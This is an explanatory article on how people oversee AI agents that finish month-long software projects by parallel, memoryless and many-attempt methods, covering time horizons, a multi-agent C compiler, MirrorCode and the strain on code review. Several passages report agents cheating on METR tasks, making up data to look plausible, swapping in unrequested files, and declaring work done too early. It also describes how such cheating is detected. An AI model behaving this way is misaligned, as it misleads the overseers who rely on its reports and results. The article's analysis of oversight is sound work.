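# Human oversight of AI agents that carry out long projects by non-human methods

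## What does it mean to oversee an AI agent on a long project?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as running code and editing files, in a loop until it stops or someone stops it. Overseeing an agent means setting its goal, following its work, intervening when needed and judging the result. People have always overseen one another in these ways, and they formed their habits with colleagues who work at a human pace and remember what happened last week. Agents now finish some software and research projects that would take a person weeks or months, often by methods that no human team would use. Anyone who relies on the results has reason to care how well the old habits work for such projects and what might replace them.

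### An agent at work on a small job

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, notes in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that "agent" has no agreed definition, and uses the term for an AI system with tools that let it take actions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes agents as pursuing goals, which users often state in everyday language.

A shop's invoicing program prints dates with the month first, and the shop's British customers misread them. The owner asks an agent for a fix. The agent's language model only takes in and produces text, so it needs a scaffold, which is the ordinary software that starts the model, gives it tools and instructions, and passes work between copies if there are several. The model writes a command to search the program's files for the code that prints dates. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the model's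 next input. The model rewrites one line and runs the shop's tests. One fails because another part of the program relied on the old order. The model changes that part too, reruns the tests, and, when they pass, writes the owner a two-line summary and stops.

All of this fits into one session, a single continuous run of the model. A session can't go on forever because the model can hold only a limited amount of text in view, called its context window. The instructions, the files it has opened and the output of every command all take up room there. Anthropic explains in its guidance for engineers that an agent in a loop keeps producing material that might matter for the next step, so something has to select what goes into the window.

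The date fix comes nowhere near filling the window. If the owner asks for a new invoicing program that handles several currencies, the window will probably fill long before the work is done. The scaffold can then do a restart, which means ending the session and starting a new one that has only what earlier sessions left in files: the code so far and perhaps a progress note. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) ("harness" is another word for scaffold) compares this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the shift before.

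Engineers sometimes add restarts for other reasons. *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Anthropic's engineers added resets to the scaffold because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end tasks too early as it neared the limit of its context window. They also warn that such fixes rest on assumptions about a model's weaknesses, which become outdated as models improve. Scaffolds therefore differ a good deal from one project to the next. Whoever writes the scaffold decides what one session can pass to another, and therefore much of what a person can later read.

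### Four tasks of oversight

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. It cites the European Union's AI Act, under which overseers should watch for anomalies, interpret outputs, reverse or disregard them where necessary, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Both accounts begin with a system that is already running. On a long project, it makes sense to include setting the goal, because people need a goal to compare the work with when they follow, correct or judge it. Oversight then consists of four tasks: setting the goal, following the work, intervening, and judging the result.

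None of these tasks requires a person to approve every step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats such approval as impossible once agents carry out long chains of actions. It recommends that people make decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is. Anthropic takes a similar view and describes effective oversight as "being in a position to intervene when it matters". This is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the second task, because a person who has lost track of the work does not know when to intervene, even if they can stop the agent.

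### A month of human work as the baseline

Suppose the shop hires a human engineer for a month to build the new invoicing program, and a manager oversees the job.

The manager and the engineer work out the goal over several conversations. In the first, which lasts an hour, the manager sets the goal but leaves a great deal out. Nobody mentions that old invoices must stay readable, but the engineer assumes it from having worked in other firms. In the second week, the engineer discovers that countries round tax differently and asks the manager a question the manager had never considered.

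Following the engineer's work mostly means reading drafts and talking. If the engineer writes two hundred lines of code a day, the manager or a colleague can read them in perhaps half an hour. After twenty working days the program has four thousand lines, and someone other than the engineer has seen nearly all of them in the order they were written.

For example, the manager might notice that the engineer stores sums of money as binary fractions, which cannot represent a value like 0.10 exactly, so the totals will contain small errors. By then, only a few days of work depend on the mistake. The manager objects, and the engineer changes the code and still remembers the objection in week three. At the end, the manager can judge the result by running some tests and trial invoices, reading the awkward parts more closely, and asking the engineer which parts they trust least.

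Much of what makes overseeing the engineer manageable was not designed for oversight. For example, the engineer works slowly enough that people can keep up with reading the drafts, and that little can be built on a bad decision before the next conversation.

The engineer's continuing memory helps too. Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, by an engineer who helped to build what became Google Docs, explains that finishing one piece of a large project leaves the engineer with more than code. They also gain a slightly better understanding of the problem, a trick for testing, and a small doubt that may join twenty others and lead to a new approach. That learning is lost if a separate agent does the piece and its memory is then discarded. A small experiment gives an idea of how much time familiarity with a project can save. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*,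 Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) report that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make some repairs to the researchers' own organisation's code as the people who maintained it. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but talent alone probably doesn't explain a gap that large.

Finally, the manager can ask the engineer to explain a choice. The answer may be mistaken or self-serving, but it comes from the person who made the choice, and the manager can compare it with what the engineer said two weeks earlier.

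Human projects often go wrong. Managers skim, and engineers leave and take their knowledge with them. The month with the engineer is the baseline here because ordinary oversight developed around this kind of work. The comparison doesn't assume that such oversight works especially well.

### Non-human methods

Agents could write the same program with thirty copies of a model working on different parts at once. The scaffold would restart each copy whenever its context window filled, and each copy would test version after version, discarding those that failed. A group of Claude copies worked in broadly this way to write a C compiler, a program that turns code in the language C into instructions for a processor. The shop might have its invoicing program by the next morning, but there would be far more drafts than anyone could read, and no single worker would have been there from beginning to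 end.

Non-human methods are ways of doing a project that people could not or would not use, such as mass parallel work, restarts without memory of earlier work, and very many discarded attempts. They differ from human methods partly in degree. Firms put many engineers on one project, and engineers throw away drafts, but no firm would pay for a thousand drafts of one function, and engineers remember the project from one day to the next. Apart from its speed, the date fix, which took a handful of commands in one session, hardly counts as non-human.

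The term "non-human methods" describes how an agent works and does not imply bad intent. An agent that discards nine hundred failed attempts is not hiding them, and the version it keeps may be better than a human engineer's. An agent could also work slowly, in one session, and still give a false account of what it did.

Legibility is how well a given reader, with given time and skill, can follow a piece of work and judge it correctly. It depends on the reader as much as on the work. A colleague may be able to follow and judge the engineer's four thousand lines in a month but not in an afternoon.

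A checker is any automatic procedure that accepts or rejects work, such as the shop's test suite or a proof assistant, which verifies mathematical proofs step by step. A reviewer is a person or an AI that reads work and judges it. A task is easy to verify when a checker can test the result with little effort while the work is under way. False success is work that a checker or reviewer accepts as done although it is wrong, incomplete or the product of cheating.

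Outcome supervision means training or judging an agent only by its final result, such as whether the invoices are correct. Process supervision means training or judging it by the steps it takes, such as whether it looked up a tax rule or guessed. The manager in the example judged both results and steps, but training a model on its steps is harder.

### What the time horizon measures

The best-known measure of how long a project an agent can handle is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%.

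Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One asks for a script that converts data from one format to another, with the rules to be inferred from examples; it takes a skilled person about 56 minutes. Human professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of their successful times gave each task its length, t. (For 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate it.) Agents then attempted each task about eight times, and automatic scoring sorted the runs into successes and failures. For each agent the researchers fitted this curve:

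p(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and the agent's results determine h and β. When a task's length t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ gives one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. σ gives 80% when its input is about 1.39, so log t must be 1.39/β below log h (in natural logarithms). For the models in the study, this made the 80% horizon four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, so its 80% horizon was roughly 18 to 28 minutes.

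The figures had risen a great deal by November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, however. If the doubling continued, models would reach tasks that take a work month (167 hours) after about two more doublings, or a little over seven months. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues had extrapolated that models would reach that length between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

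GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of similar length, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent can therefore complete a particular project well beyond its horizon, especially if the project is easy to verify.

An overseer also can't learn from a horizon how the agent did the work. The calculation uses only how long each task takes people and whether the agent's result passed. A passing result would count the same whether it came from one careful session or from many copies of the agent and a thousand failed drafts. METR does exclude work that splits trivially into pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

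An AI agent's time horizon is measured by how long tasks take humans, though people often mistake it for the time the agent spends working. METR estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, whereas Anthropic found that only about one in a thousand uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code, its coding agent, lasted longer than roughly 42 minutes. The comparison is loose because users interrupt Claude Code and METR's tests involve no user. Human time is also an uneven guide to how difficult tasks are for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

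The scoring also leaves out legibility. Second Thoughts points out that it checks whether code passes its tests, not whether anyone can easily understand it. METR found that agents do substantially worse when the scoring is holistic. A pass may also be a false success. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives three resulting time horizons: about 11 hours if the cheating runs count as failures, about 71 hours if they are excluded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considered none of the three robust. To find such runs, its staff use language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious ones, which people then review by hand.

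## How do agents complete projects that would take people months?

In early 2026, sixteen copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 spent two weeks writing a C compiler that can build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes the project in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. He wrote the scaffold and the tests and left almost all of the programming to the agents. No part of the method is complicated, and most of it is ordinary software arranged around a model that works for a few hours at a time.

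### A compiler from 2,000 sessions

A coding agent given a large job usually does part of it, then stops and waits for a person to answer a question or ask for more. Carlini avoided this by running Claude Code in an endless loop, which starts a new session with the same written instructions whenever the previous one finishes. The instructions describe the problem and direct the agent to break it into small pieces, track what it is working on, choose what to do next, and continue until the result is perfect.

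Nobody was there to approve individual commands, so the loop also turned off Claude Code's permission requests. That would be risky on an ordinary computer, so each agent ran in a container, a closed-off environment with its own files. One agent still accidentally ended its own loop with a command that shut down the program running it.

After each restart, an agent needed significant time to work out where the project stood. The instructions therefore required agents to keep detailed introductory files and progress notes up to date for their successors. When an agent got stuck on a bug, it often kept a running list of failed approaches and remaining tasks, which could save the next agent from repeating those approaches.

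A single loop can do only one thing at a time, so sixteen ran in parallel. The agents shared their code through git, a program that records every change to a set of files and combines changes from different people. A central copy of the project sat outside the containers, and each agent worked on its own copy. Before starting a task, such as writing the part of the compiler that reads C's "if" statements, an agent claimed it by adding a small text file named after the task to a folder of current tasks. If another agent tried to claim the same task, git's rules for combining changes forced it to choose a different one.

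The first agent then wrote its code, fetched whatever the others had finished and combined it with its own changes. It sent the result to the central copy and deleted its claim. The changes often conflicted, but the agents could usually resolve the conflicts themselves. The session then ended, and the loop started a new one in a fresh container.

Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. An agent working alone will solve whatever problem the tests define, so if the tests are flawed, it will solve the wrong problem. Carlini collected existing compiler test suites, wrote scripts that build open-source programs with the new compiler, and added tests for mistakes the agents kept making. Near the end of the project, new features frequently broke old ones, and Carlini needed stricter automatic checks to stop agents from adding changes that broke working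 code.

The tests also had to suit a language model. Thousands of lines of test output would fill the context window, so the tests printed a few lines and saved the rest to a file. Each error went on a single line with its reason, so that an agent could find it by searching. Agents also can't tell how much time has passed, and some would spend hours running tests instead of fixing bugs. To prevent this, a fast option ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could notice when something had stopped working. Samples differed between agents, so that together they covered everything.

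### How one stuck task became many

While hundreds of separate tests were failing, the agents could easily split the work by each picking a different test. Once the compiler passed 99% of the test suite, each agent worked on getting a different open-source program, such as the database SQLite, to compile. Then the agents got stuck on the Linux kernel. Having sixteen agents no longer helped, because building the kernel is one giant task, and every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes.

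Carlini's solution used GCC, a compiler that already builds the kernel correctly. A compiler translates a program's source files separately, so two compilers can each handle some of the files in the same kernel. The test compiled most of the files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the files their compiler had handled. If it failed, the test could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow the search. Halving the suspect files each time would find one bad file among 64 in six rounds. Different agents could now fix different bugs in different files. A few bugs appeared only when the agents' compiler handled two particular files together, and finding those pairs took more searching.

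The agents could already detect that the kernel failed. Using GCC as a reference, they could also find where it failed, which split one task into many.

Some agents could also specialise because they ran in parallel. Language models often write code that duplicates what a program already does, so one agent's job was to merge duplicates. Others worked on the compiler's speed, the efficiency of the code it produces, the overall design, and the documentation.

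### What the agents produced

The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000, which Carlini considers a fraction of the cost of writing the compiler by hand. If all sixteen loops ran without a break for the two weeks, an average session lasted a little under three hours. The agents read 2 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and wrote 140 million.

The finished compiler has 100,000 lines of Rust code. If a line averages ten to fifteen tokens, the compiler contains only about 1% of the tokens the agents wrote. The rest must have gone into things like commands, reasoning, notes, and code that a later session replaced. At 200 lines a day, the engineer in the shop example would need 500 working days to write that much code. Line counts are a rough measure of work, though, and an expert might need fewer lines.

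The compiler builds a working Linux kernel for three families of processors. It also compiles several large programs, including the video tool FFmpeg, and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. The agents had no internet access and used only Rust's standard library. The previous model, Opus 4.5, could write a compiler that passed large test suites, but not one that could compile any large real project.

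The compiler still can't replace GCC. It fails to compile some projects, and the programs it produces are less efficient than GCC's even with GCC's optimisations turned off. The agents' tools for the last steps of producing a runnable program were still buggy, so the demonstration used GCC's. Carlini considers the code reasonable but nowhere near what an expert Rust programmer might write.

The compiler also uses GCC to compile one part of the kernel. On ordinary PC processors, Linux needs a small piece of 16-bit code to start up. This code must fit in 32 kilobytes, but the agents' compiler produced more than 60. Carlini calls using GCC here cheating. Several attempts to fix the compiler's limitations only partly succeeded, and new features and fixes kept breaking things that already worked.

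"Autonomous" is a fair description of the programming, but Carlini made several of the decisions that the project depended on. He outlined the design, chose the tests, gave some agents special roles and thought of using GCC to divide up the kernel. The project is therefore good evidence that agents can write a very large program once someone has worked out how to check the work and share it out, but weaker evidence that they could have worked this out themselves.

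### Teams with and without a manager

No agent on the compiler team planned the project or handed out tasks, and the agents communicated only through the shared files. Each one usually took whatever seemed the most obvious next problem. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, switched to a hierarchy in its own multi-agent experiment after flat coordination failed. Planner agents break the project into tasks, and worker agents carry them out.

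A hierarchy makes particular agents responsible for the whole project. In a flat team, an important problem that isn't obvious can go unaddressed indefinitely because every agent can leave it to the next one. A planner might also have noticed sooner that sixteen agents were fixing the same kernel bug. But it would still have needed a way to split the job, and its own mistakes would spread to every worker it instructed.

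### Rebuilding programs without their source code

One compiler, which a researcher chose to find a model's limits, can't show how often such projects succeed. *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, covers a wider range of software, with 25 target programs from small Unix utilities to bioinformatics and cryptography tools. For each one, an agent has to write a program that behaves exactly the same, without seeing the original source code.

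The agent gets the original program's documentation and some example tests, and it can run the program with any input and look at the output. If the program prints calendars, for example, the agent can run it for February 2024, study the layout, write code that should produce the same page, and compare the two outputs. The agent has to design the new program's structure itself because it has no code to translate.

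An agent could pass all the tests it can see by storing the right answer to each one. Epoch AI explains that the benchmark guards against this by hiding an average of 34% of the tests from the agent. Scoring happens in a separate environment that doesn't contain the original program, so an agent can't succeed by passing inputs to the original. (The compiler's use of GCC for 16-bit code would fail under a rule like this.) Epoch AI also told agents to try to cheat, and none succeeded with the current scaffold. A task counts as solved only if the new program passes every test, and most programs have hundreds or thousands of tests.

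The scaffold is much simpler than the compiler team's. A single agent can run commands, edit files and score its code on the visible tests any number of times. When the context window fills up, the scaffold condenses the earlier material so the agent can continue.

In the best-known result, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes that a human engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks, which is roughly 6 to 49 times as many hours, assuming a 40-hour week. The range is wide because it is an estimate, and no engineer did the task for comparison. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed one on an obscure command for editing dates. They don't quite count as solutions under the benchmark's own rule, but Epoch AI reasonably calls them near-perfect.

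Other runs lasted far longer, including one in which an agent worked on one of the largest programs for 19 days without human intervention, at a cost of $2,600. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reported that Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate, at 56%. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and says that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored only about 30%. All the models reliably rebuilt the small programs, but none rebuilt any of the largest.

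Even the failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests. Someone who tried a few commands in such a program might easily think it was finished.

Stronger models have since replaced all three, so these scores describe the situation in mid-2026. They also can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's current leaderboard, which leaves out the small programs and uses 15 medium and large ones. Each program generally has one version in the popular language Go and another in the much rarer Ada. Agents attempt each of the 30 tasks three times, with up to seven days and 10 billion tokens per attempt.

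A more basic doubt is whether the models remember the original programs. All the public targets are open-source, and the models probably saw their code in training. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorisation and found that agents rebuilt several with no such signs and failed to rebuild some that had them. Memorisation therefore doesn't explain most of the results, although it may have helped. The same doubt applies to the C compiler, because an agent without internet access can still draw on compilers it saw in training.

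### Why single mistakes do little harm

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has run similar projects with a purpose-built scaffold, some of them on tasks with no solutions online for a model to have memorised. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" stands for software engineering) gives the results and an explanation for them. Two of the projects would take 3 to 30 person-years to complete, and the agents did what looks like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. In one case their program matched or nearly matched a large commercial product in some respects, although it had bugs and lacked some features. Greenblatt doesn't identify the projects, so outsiders can't check these estimates.

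In March 2026 Greenblatt estimated a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years for software tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas. This was about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, but Greenblatt had expected it to be only about four times. The horizon at a 90% success rate was much shorter.

According to Greenblatt, an agent can write a set of tests and then spend a very long time improving its work against them. It will misunderstand things and make bad choices along the way, but the tests expose many of these mistakes, the agent fixes them, and few do lasting damage. If the tests might be wrong, several agents can write them independently, or one agent can keep improving them as the project goes on. An agent that could always notice and fix its mistakes could finish a project of any length, limited only by cost.

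Checking each step and redoing those that fail can make a long project much more likely to succeed. Suppose a project takes 1,000 steps, and an agent gets each one wrong 1% of the time. If any mistake ruins the project, it succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts (0.99 to the power of 1,000). If a checker catches 99.9% of mistakes and the agent redoes each step until the checker accepts it, the project succeeds about 99% of the time. With a checker that catches only 90% of mistakes, it succeeds about 36% of the time.

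The figures would differ in real projects, where one mistake often leads to others and a late test may reveal an early error. Still, they help explain why Carlini wanted nearly perfect tests.

When a task is easy to check, AI companies can also train a model on it by rewarding the attempts that pass. The trained model can then use similar checks while it works, and Greenblatt suspects that this helps more than the training does. Agents seem to do much worse on tasks that a company can score in training but that the agent can't easily check for itself. Performance seems to drop again, but by less, on tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

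The agents in these projects did not have especially good judgement. They often set poor priorities and tended to declare the work finished before trying any serious improvements. Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing guidance at the start and later had to remind them to keep going and to clean up their code. Because they kept iterating, their poor choices slowed the work but did not ruin it. Greenblatt expects that 15 minutes of human advice each day would be well worth the time, since many of the mistakes are obvious even to someone who hardly knows the project. However, the agents were not very good at using advice.

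Easy verification was also not always enough. Greenblatt gave the agents an AI development task that required improving something experts had already optimised. The agents could easily measure their progress, but they made only as much as humans would make in a few days to a little over a week. They had few good ideas, which verification could not supply, and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

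### Easy to check or easy to divide?

Another possible explanation for these successes is that the projects suit agents mainly because they divide into pieces that a worker with little context can complete. If a project needs little of the learning that human engineers carry from one piece to the next, agents lose little by restarting, and a firm can add almost as many agents as it wants.

The two explanations are hard to tell apart because a large test suite is both a check on the work and a list of small jobs. The Linux kernel helps separate them because, for a time, it was easy to check but hard to divide. Any agent could find out whether the kernel worked, yet sixteen agents did no better than one until GCC split up the task. Similarly, the 16-bit code had a clear size limit, but the problem did not break down into separate bugs, and the agents never solved it.

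MirrorCode's result fits either explanation. A single agent does all the work, which seems to favour Greenblatt's account, but that agent can still divide the project over time. It can work through gotree's forty-odd commands more or less one by one, with little of the earlier work in view.

The two accounts are closer than they first appear. Greenblatt accepts that some software is much harder to build by gradual improvement, such as systems in which many computers act at the same time, or programs that depend on clever algorithms. With such software, someone has to understand the whole before changing a part. Agents probably need both work that they can do in small pieces and an easy way to check it. If checks were enough, a firm could extend these methods to new kinds of work just by writing better tests. But if the work must also be divisible, someone has to find out how to divide it,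 and in the compiler project a person had to do that.

The agents also had the advantage of copying existing software when they built the compiler and the MirrorCode programs. GCC already provided a reference for what a C compiler should do in almost every case, and an agent can run each MirrorCode target to find the right answer. Greenblatt finds agents especially good at writing replacements for existing software. The shop's new invoicing program has no original to copy. An agent could easily test whether the totals add up, but it couldn't learn from a test how the owner wants to handle a country's tax rules. It also couldn't test whether old invoices stay readable unless somebody first thought of that requirement.

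### How agents do other kinds of work

Most office work has no test suite. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared people and agents on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The tasks ranged from checking attendance records to designing a logo, and were far smaller than building a compiler. Three experienced freelancers did each task with whatever tools they liked, including AI. Four agent setups each did all 16 tasks, which gave 48 human and 64 agent recordings.

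Recordings of mouse clicks and key presses are almost impossible to interpret directly, so Wang and colleagues turned each one into a workflow, a series of steps that each have a stated goal. Their software first cut the recording wherever the screen changed sharply, for example when someone switched from a browser to a code editor. A language model then joined neighbouring pieces that served the same purpose. Widening a column, making a header bold and adding borders might become a single step called "format the data sheet". Finally, a language model matched the steps in a human workflow with those in an agent's, and the researchers corrected the matches by hand. They could then calculate how many steps the two workflows shared and how often the shared steps came in the same order.

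The agents followed steps that somewhat resembled the people's, but carried them out very differently. They wrote programs for essentially every task, even when they could use a mouse and had been trained to do so. The contrast was greatest in design, where people mostly used visual tools and looked at what they were making, while agents wrote code to generate the page or image. This approach is natural for a system that mainly produces text, but it can leave an agent with a poor idea of how its work looks. Wang and colleagues found that problems with vision were among the agents' weaknesses.

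The agents finished in 88.3% to 96.6% less time than the average person and cost 90.4% to 96.2% less. A task that took a person 100 minutes would take an agent about 3 to 12 minutes. However, the agents' work was worse. Some made up data to make the result look plausible. Others couldn't read the files they were given and used a web research tool to find different ones. An employer saves less than the full difference in cost if someone then has to find and redo such work.

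The human recordings contain some evidence of that extra work. Workers who handed work over to AI became 17.7% slower, largely because they spent more time checking and debugging, while those who used AI to help with steps of their usual process became 24.3% more efficient. The sample is small, and the workers chose how to use AI, so the types of task may account for part of the difference.

The agents in this study are now old. One ran on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which were much weaker than the models of late 2026. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two in the title, which lead its general index of AI capabilities. The tasks and the standard differ from those of Wang and colleagues, so the two studies can't show how much quality has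 improved. But even the best models still fall short on ordinary professional work, months after a weaker one rebuilt gotree almost perfectly. Greenblatt had a similar problem when trying to automate research projects. The biggest obstacle was that agents made poor choices or thought something was good when it wasn't.

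## Why is work done this way harder for people to oversee?

An agent that mistakes poor work for good needs someone else to judge its work. In the shop example, the manager could do this because the engineer wrote slowly, remembered the project and could explain it. Non-human methods remove most of these advantages, starting with the manager's ability to read everything.

### More than anyone can read

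The agents that wrote the C compiler produced 140 million tokens in two weeks, or roughly 105 million words if a token is about three quarters of a word. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 7,000 hours to read them, which is well over three years of 40-hour weeks. Nearly ninety people would have had to read full-time to keep up with the agents. The estimate is rough because much of the text is code and commands, which few people read that fast.

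Nobody needs to read all of it, because the finished compiler has only 100,000 lines. At the shop manager's pace of 200 lines in half an hour, reading those would take 250 hours, or about six weeks. A determined reader could manage that, but only after the project was over. By then, everything else would already depend on a mistake like the shop engineer's bad way of storing sums of money.

Ordinary companies already have a milder version of this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues traditionally review before it is merged. The monthly average rose from about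 21 pull requests per developer to 44, and by the end the company labelled around 90% of them as AI-written. Total volume tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The median length of a change also rose, from 35 lines to 61.

Human reviewers could not keep up. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Meanwhile, the share that received an automatic AI review rose from 19% to 84%.

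The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier one fell slightly after human review declined. It should soon have risen if the lost reviews had been stopping many serious mistakes. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to start a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. These results are evidence against the fear that AI-written code quickly starts to fail once people stop reading it closely. They may also mean that much of the old reviewing caught little.

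Reverts can't show much more than that. A revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides that undoing the change is the best remedy. Counting reverts therefore misses unnoticed faults, faults that a programmer patches over, and code that works but is hard to modify. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability. The rapid growth in pull requests also lowers the share that are reverted. Each developer's reverts increased by a factor of about 1.4, but pull requests as a whole increased by a factor of 1.8.

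Review has also become less thorough outside this company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) analysed open-source projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate on changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% on other changes. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes without such traces, so for those changes at least, they seem to review as often as before but comment less. Comments are only a rough sign of attention, since a change that is twice as long may not need twice as many.

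Developers also describe producing more code than people can review. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 people who build software engineering agents, nearly all of whom also program with them. One recalled that a week's commits, or saved changes, used to contain a few hundred lines and now contain 10,000 to 20,000. "People have started to give up," the developer said. Reading that much code at the shop manager's pace would take 25 to 50 hours. Another developer described a backlog of pull requests because colleagues worked quickly but did not review all the work. These accounts are recollections rather than measurements, but they agree well with the company's figures.

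*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and its interviews suggest that rising volume may be one reason. Using AI saves reading time, but the reviewer relies partly on one model's account of what another model did.

### Nobody to ask

A manager who hasn't read all of an engineer's work can still ask the engineer about it. But nearly 2,000 sessions wrote the compiler, producing about 70,000 tokens each on average, and no session ever held more than a small part of the project's history.

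Suppose agents built the shop's invoicing program in this way, and the owner wants to know why it rounds tax on each item rather than on the total. The owner can ask in a new session and will probably get a fluent answer. But if the files don't record the reason, the answer is a guess at what a sensible programmer might have intended. The owner needs to know whether the rounding was a legal requirement or an accident before changing it, and can't learn that from a guess.

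The reasons for a design often exist only in developers' heads. One interviewee told Lyu and colleagues that a person can ask a colleague why the code looks the way it does, "but the model has no way to ask." If agents wrote the code, the person has no colleague to ask either.

Good notes help a great deal. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a platform for a healthcare practice, built through coding agents by an operator with no formal training in software engineering. The agents began every session by rereading a rulebook, lists of current tasks and problems, and instructions for recurring jobs. At the end of a session, they could propose lessons, and the operator approved the ones to keep for later sessions. Still, a rulebook contains only what someone thought worth writing down, and six months later an overseer may well have a question that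 nobody foresaw. Complete logs would contain more of the answers, but the overseer would again face 7,000 hours of reading.

An agent's lack of memory makes it harder to find out why its work looks as it does, but it also makes the work easier to reject. David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails and is chief technology officer of the software company 37signals, describes this advantage in the company's July 2026 podcast episode *AI challenges in software development*. When a senior programmer throws away AI-written code, nobody takes offence, because a new session has no attachment to it. A human engineer might defend a month's work, and a manager might accept something mediocre to avoid the argument.

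### Good changes that add up to a bad program

In early 2026, Hansson's company was finishing Basecamp 5, the new version of its project management software. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for DHH* (Hansson's initials), he recalls that by February agents seemed good enough for the company's designers to do the programming themselves. The designers prompted agents to build the features they wanted. This produced many pull requests that were perhaps justifiable individually, but that "taken all together, destroyed the architecture of the system". People then had to repair the architecture by hand.

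Hansson explains in more detail how this happened at 37signals. An agent builds whatever the designer asks for, where a human programmer might have suggested a version that did 90% of it with 10% of the complexity. The agent may also write 700 lines where 35 would do. After perhaps twenty features made this way, the program has no coherent structure, and each fix may break two other things. The company eventually decided that designers could build anything to try out an idea, but someone more senior had to review their Ruby or JavaScript code before it went into the product. The reviewer might keep the design and discard all the code.

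Reviewing each change separately doesn't prevent this kind of damage, because a pull request mainly shows the lines that change, and the problem is often how those lines relate to the rest of the program. For example, agents might add twelve features to the shop's invoicing program, each with its own function for rounding tax. Every function is correct and easy to read, and passes its tests. A reviewer who looks at one of them has no reason to object unless they remember the other eleven. When the tax rule changes, someone has to find all twelve, and any they miss will produce wrong invoices. The number of possible conflicts also grows faster than the number of changes. Twenty features form 190 pairs, but a reviewer who checks each feature separately makes only twenty checks.

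Several people in the study by Lyu and colleagues had found that agents tended to add conditions to functions that were already very long, and to create new helper functions when there were already too many. One developer found the same thousand lines in two places, along with a function that nothing used. The agent had not removed the old version, so anyone reading the code had to understand both.

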